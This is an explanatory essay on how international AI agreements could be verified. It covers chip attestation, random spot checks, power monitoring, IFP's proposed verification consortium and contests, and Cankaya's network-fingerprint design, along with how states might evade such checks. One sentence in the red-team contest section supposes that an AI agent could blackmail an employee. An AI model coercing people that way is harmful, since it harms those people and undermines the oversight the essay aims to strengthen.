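Governments sometimes sign agreements they cannot verify. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining it. A country that kept a similar promise about AI could fall behind one that broke it. IFP concludes from nuclear arms control that states often will not sign an agreement until they have a way to verify it. It expects that with today's tools, states would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres.

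Most proposals aim to verify how a country uses its AI chips. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), frontier training needs enormous computing power, and large data centres are easier to observe than data or algorithms. There are three main ways to verify chip use.

Some chips can already sign a report about the code they are running, much as a camera can sign a video. A country relying on these reports has to trust that nobody has extracted the chip's secret key and that the manufacturer has not built in a way to fake them.

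In a spot check, the verifier picks a few computations at random and repeats them to see whether they match what the owner declared. Fist and colleagues compare this to a tax audit, which deters fraud without examining every receipt. If the verifier repeats a share *s* of all computations and a forbidden project needs *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If the verifier repeats one in every 1,000 computations, it has a 99.3% chance of detecting a project that needs 5,000 computations, but only a 9.5% chance of detecting one that needs 100. The calculation assumes that the owner has recorded every computation honestly.

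Power readings reveal less but are simpler to collect. Training a model and answering users' questions draw electricity in different patterns, so a meter can indicate the type of work without access to any data. Fist and colleagues cite early evidence that telling the two apart may be trivial if the owner is not disguising the work. An owner violating an agreement would disguise it, perhaps by running dummy computations.

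None of these methods finds a secret data centre, so IFP would leave that to intelligence agencies, using satellite images, chip sales records and spies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that images of building sites sometimes did not match the companies' announcements.

Someone also has to act on a warning. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, proposes an inspection body that would be activated automatically by certain anomalies, because states rarely accuse a violator that has a powerful ally. Such a clause is well suited to early drafting, when nobody yet knows who will be accused.

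### IFP's plan to make the tools ready

IFP judged in August 2026 that no verification technology was mature and that, even on an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide were working on verification. It proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and CAISI. The consortium would decide what governments and companies need to verify and by when, then fund the work.

Researchers would first get hardware to experiment on and break. A single advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal test cluster perhaps tens of millions. Small prizes would reward solutions to well-defined problems, such as recognising the type of work from power readings that someone has tampered with. They would also reward progress on cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer, which today take far too much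 computing. Earlier prizes for this kind of cryptography paid out over $4 million and brought average speed-ups of 2.3 to 11.3 times.

The most original proposal is a contest between teams from AI companies and national institutes. Each team would run real AI work on its own small cluster under a mock agreement, such as one that allows inference (using a model) but not pre-training (training one from scratch). Teams would win money for breaking the agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken it. If ten teams each had 100 chips, at the $50,000 per chip assumed earlier, the chips would cost $50 million, though IFP hopes companies would donate much of the hardware.

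Such a contest would expose weaknesses that a friendly demonstration would miss. Fist and colleagues acknowledge that it would not match an attack by a major intelligence service. It would also probably not reveal that an agent could blackmail an employee. The last step is to test whether the tools work together in a pilot data centre at a reasonable cost.

IFP also wants the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to build complete prototypes, as it did for nuclear testing. Because the agency started Project Vela in 1959, it was able to put its first satellites for detecting secret nuclear tests into orbit in October 1963, a week after the Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect.

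### Prototypes and tests so far

There is no public sign that anyone has set up the consortium, and the experiments published so far are small. *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size* describes a test on two Nvidia V100 chips, a model from 2017. A verifier who could not see the code used power draw, memory use and traffic between the chips to estimate how much training had taken place. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* describes work by Rahman and Tajdari (2026), who used once-a-second readings that Nvidia chips already provide to distinguish types of language-model work. Neither test reproduced the conditions of a data centre owned by a hostile government.

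*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) comes closer to that case, but the system is only a proposal. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. In the design, devices on the network cables copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips and compute a short fingerprint of it. The verifier receives only the fingerprints. Later it picks some at random, and the owner must produce original records that match them.

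Three isolated computers inside the owner's data centre then repeat the work. The owner trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. The computers release a result only if all three agree, and that result can be as brief as "compliant". This partly answers China's objection to outside access, because the model weights never leave the data centre.

Some of the components exist. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, uses 60 commercial devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic, and arms-control researchers have built computers that analyse a nuclear warhead and show inspectors only a yes or no. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has begun testing network taps and a way to prove that a chip's memory holds nothing hidden. But Cankaya knows of no hardwired device that strips secret messages out of network traffic, and does not yet know how often innocent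 faults would look like cheating, which matters because frequent false alarms could destroy an agreement as surely as real violations.

### How the texts and tools age

A treaty's procedures for inspections and disputes should last for years, but its computing thresholds, like those in domestic drafts, should go in an annex that states can revise. Political support can disappear before either becomes outdated, since a new government may disown a draft that its predecessor negotiated.

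Some of the tools go out of date faster than others. A power meter needs recalibrating for each generation of chips. Nvidia's B200 does about 2.9 times as much computing per watt as the A100, so a verifier who used A100 figures to estimate computing from the power drawn by B200s would miss roughly two-thirds of it.

New training methods can also defeat a verification tool without any change in hardware. One proposed tool would limit the speed of the links between chips so that they can run a model but not train a large one together. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* examines how much a training method that needs less communication weakens this limit, and warns that other methods may need even less.

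Signing features on chips arrive too slowly. If owners replace a quarter of their chips each year, half of the chips will still lack a new feature two years after its launch. Cankaya therefore wants equipment that fits existing data centres, takes weeks or months to install, and costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally under 1%. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) places the device on the link between the data centre and the outside world, so the device does not depend on any particular chip. It would still have to keep up with faster network connections.

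A government could afford to maintain the tools. Nvidia has launched a new generation of chips about every two years, so buying one $3 million rack from each generation would cost about $1.5 million a year. Having ten specialists test the tools for a week each quarter would add $200,000 a year, at the $5,000 per specialist per week assumed earlier.

### Would readiness help a rival?

A government that would otherwise refuse limits on AI, because its companies would lose ground if a rival cheated, may accept them if it has a draft treaty and working monitors. IFP accepts that rules binding only American companies could put them at a disadvantage against Chinese ones, but argues that verification would make it possible to agree on a narrow limit that binds both countries. Without verification, a frightened government could do little except stop AI development altogether.

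This is a good reply to the fear of a one-sided slowdown, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks every limit on AI research is a mistake. A limit can also be only as narrow as the tools can verify. One of IFP's examples, permitting a type of training only when it makes models safer, may be impossible to verify even in principle.

Espionage is a more practical worry, since the equipment would put a rival's devices next to a country's most valuable models. In Cankaya's design, the owner sees a copy of everything that leaves, but Cankaya concedes that there is almost no tolerance for leaks from the computers that repeat the work. Fist and colleagues want to keep the verifiable data centre separate from the most secure one for a similar reason. But the danger begins when a country installs the equipment around its best models, so a test cluster with no secrets on it carries little risk.

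A rival might also use negotiations to gain time. The United States has so far kept competing while it talks, and BigGo Finance reports that it tightened controls on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen summit. IFP recommends both competing and negotiating. It also recommends that American officials use the new dialogue to discuss which verification methods each country would accept, because China may distrust a tool that the US government helped to build.
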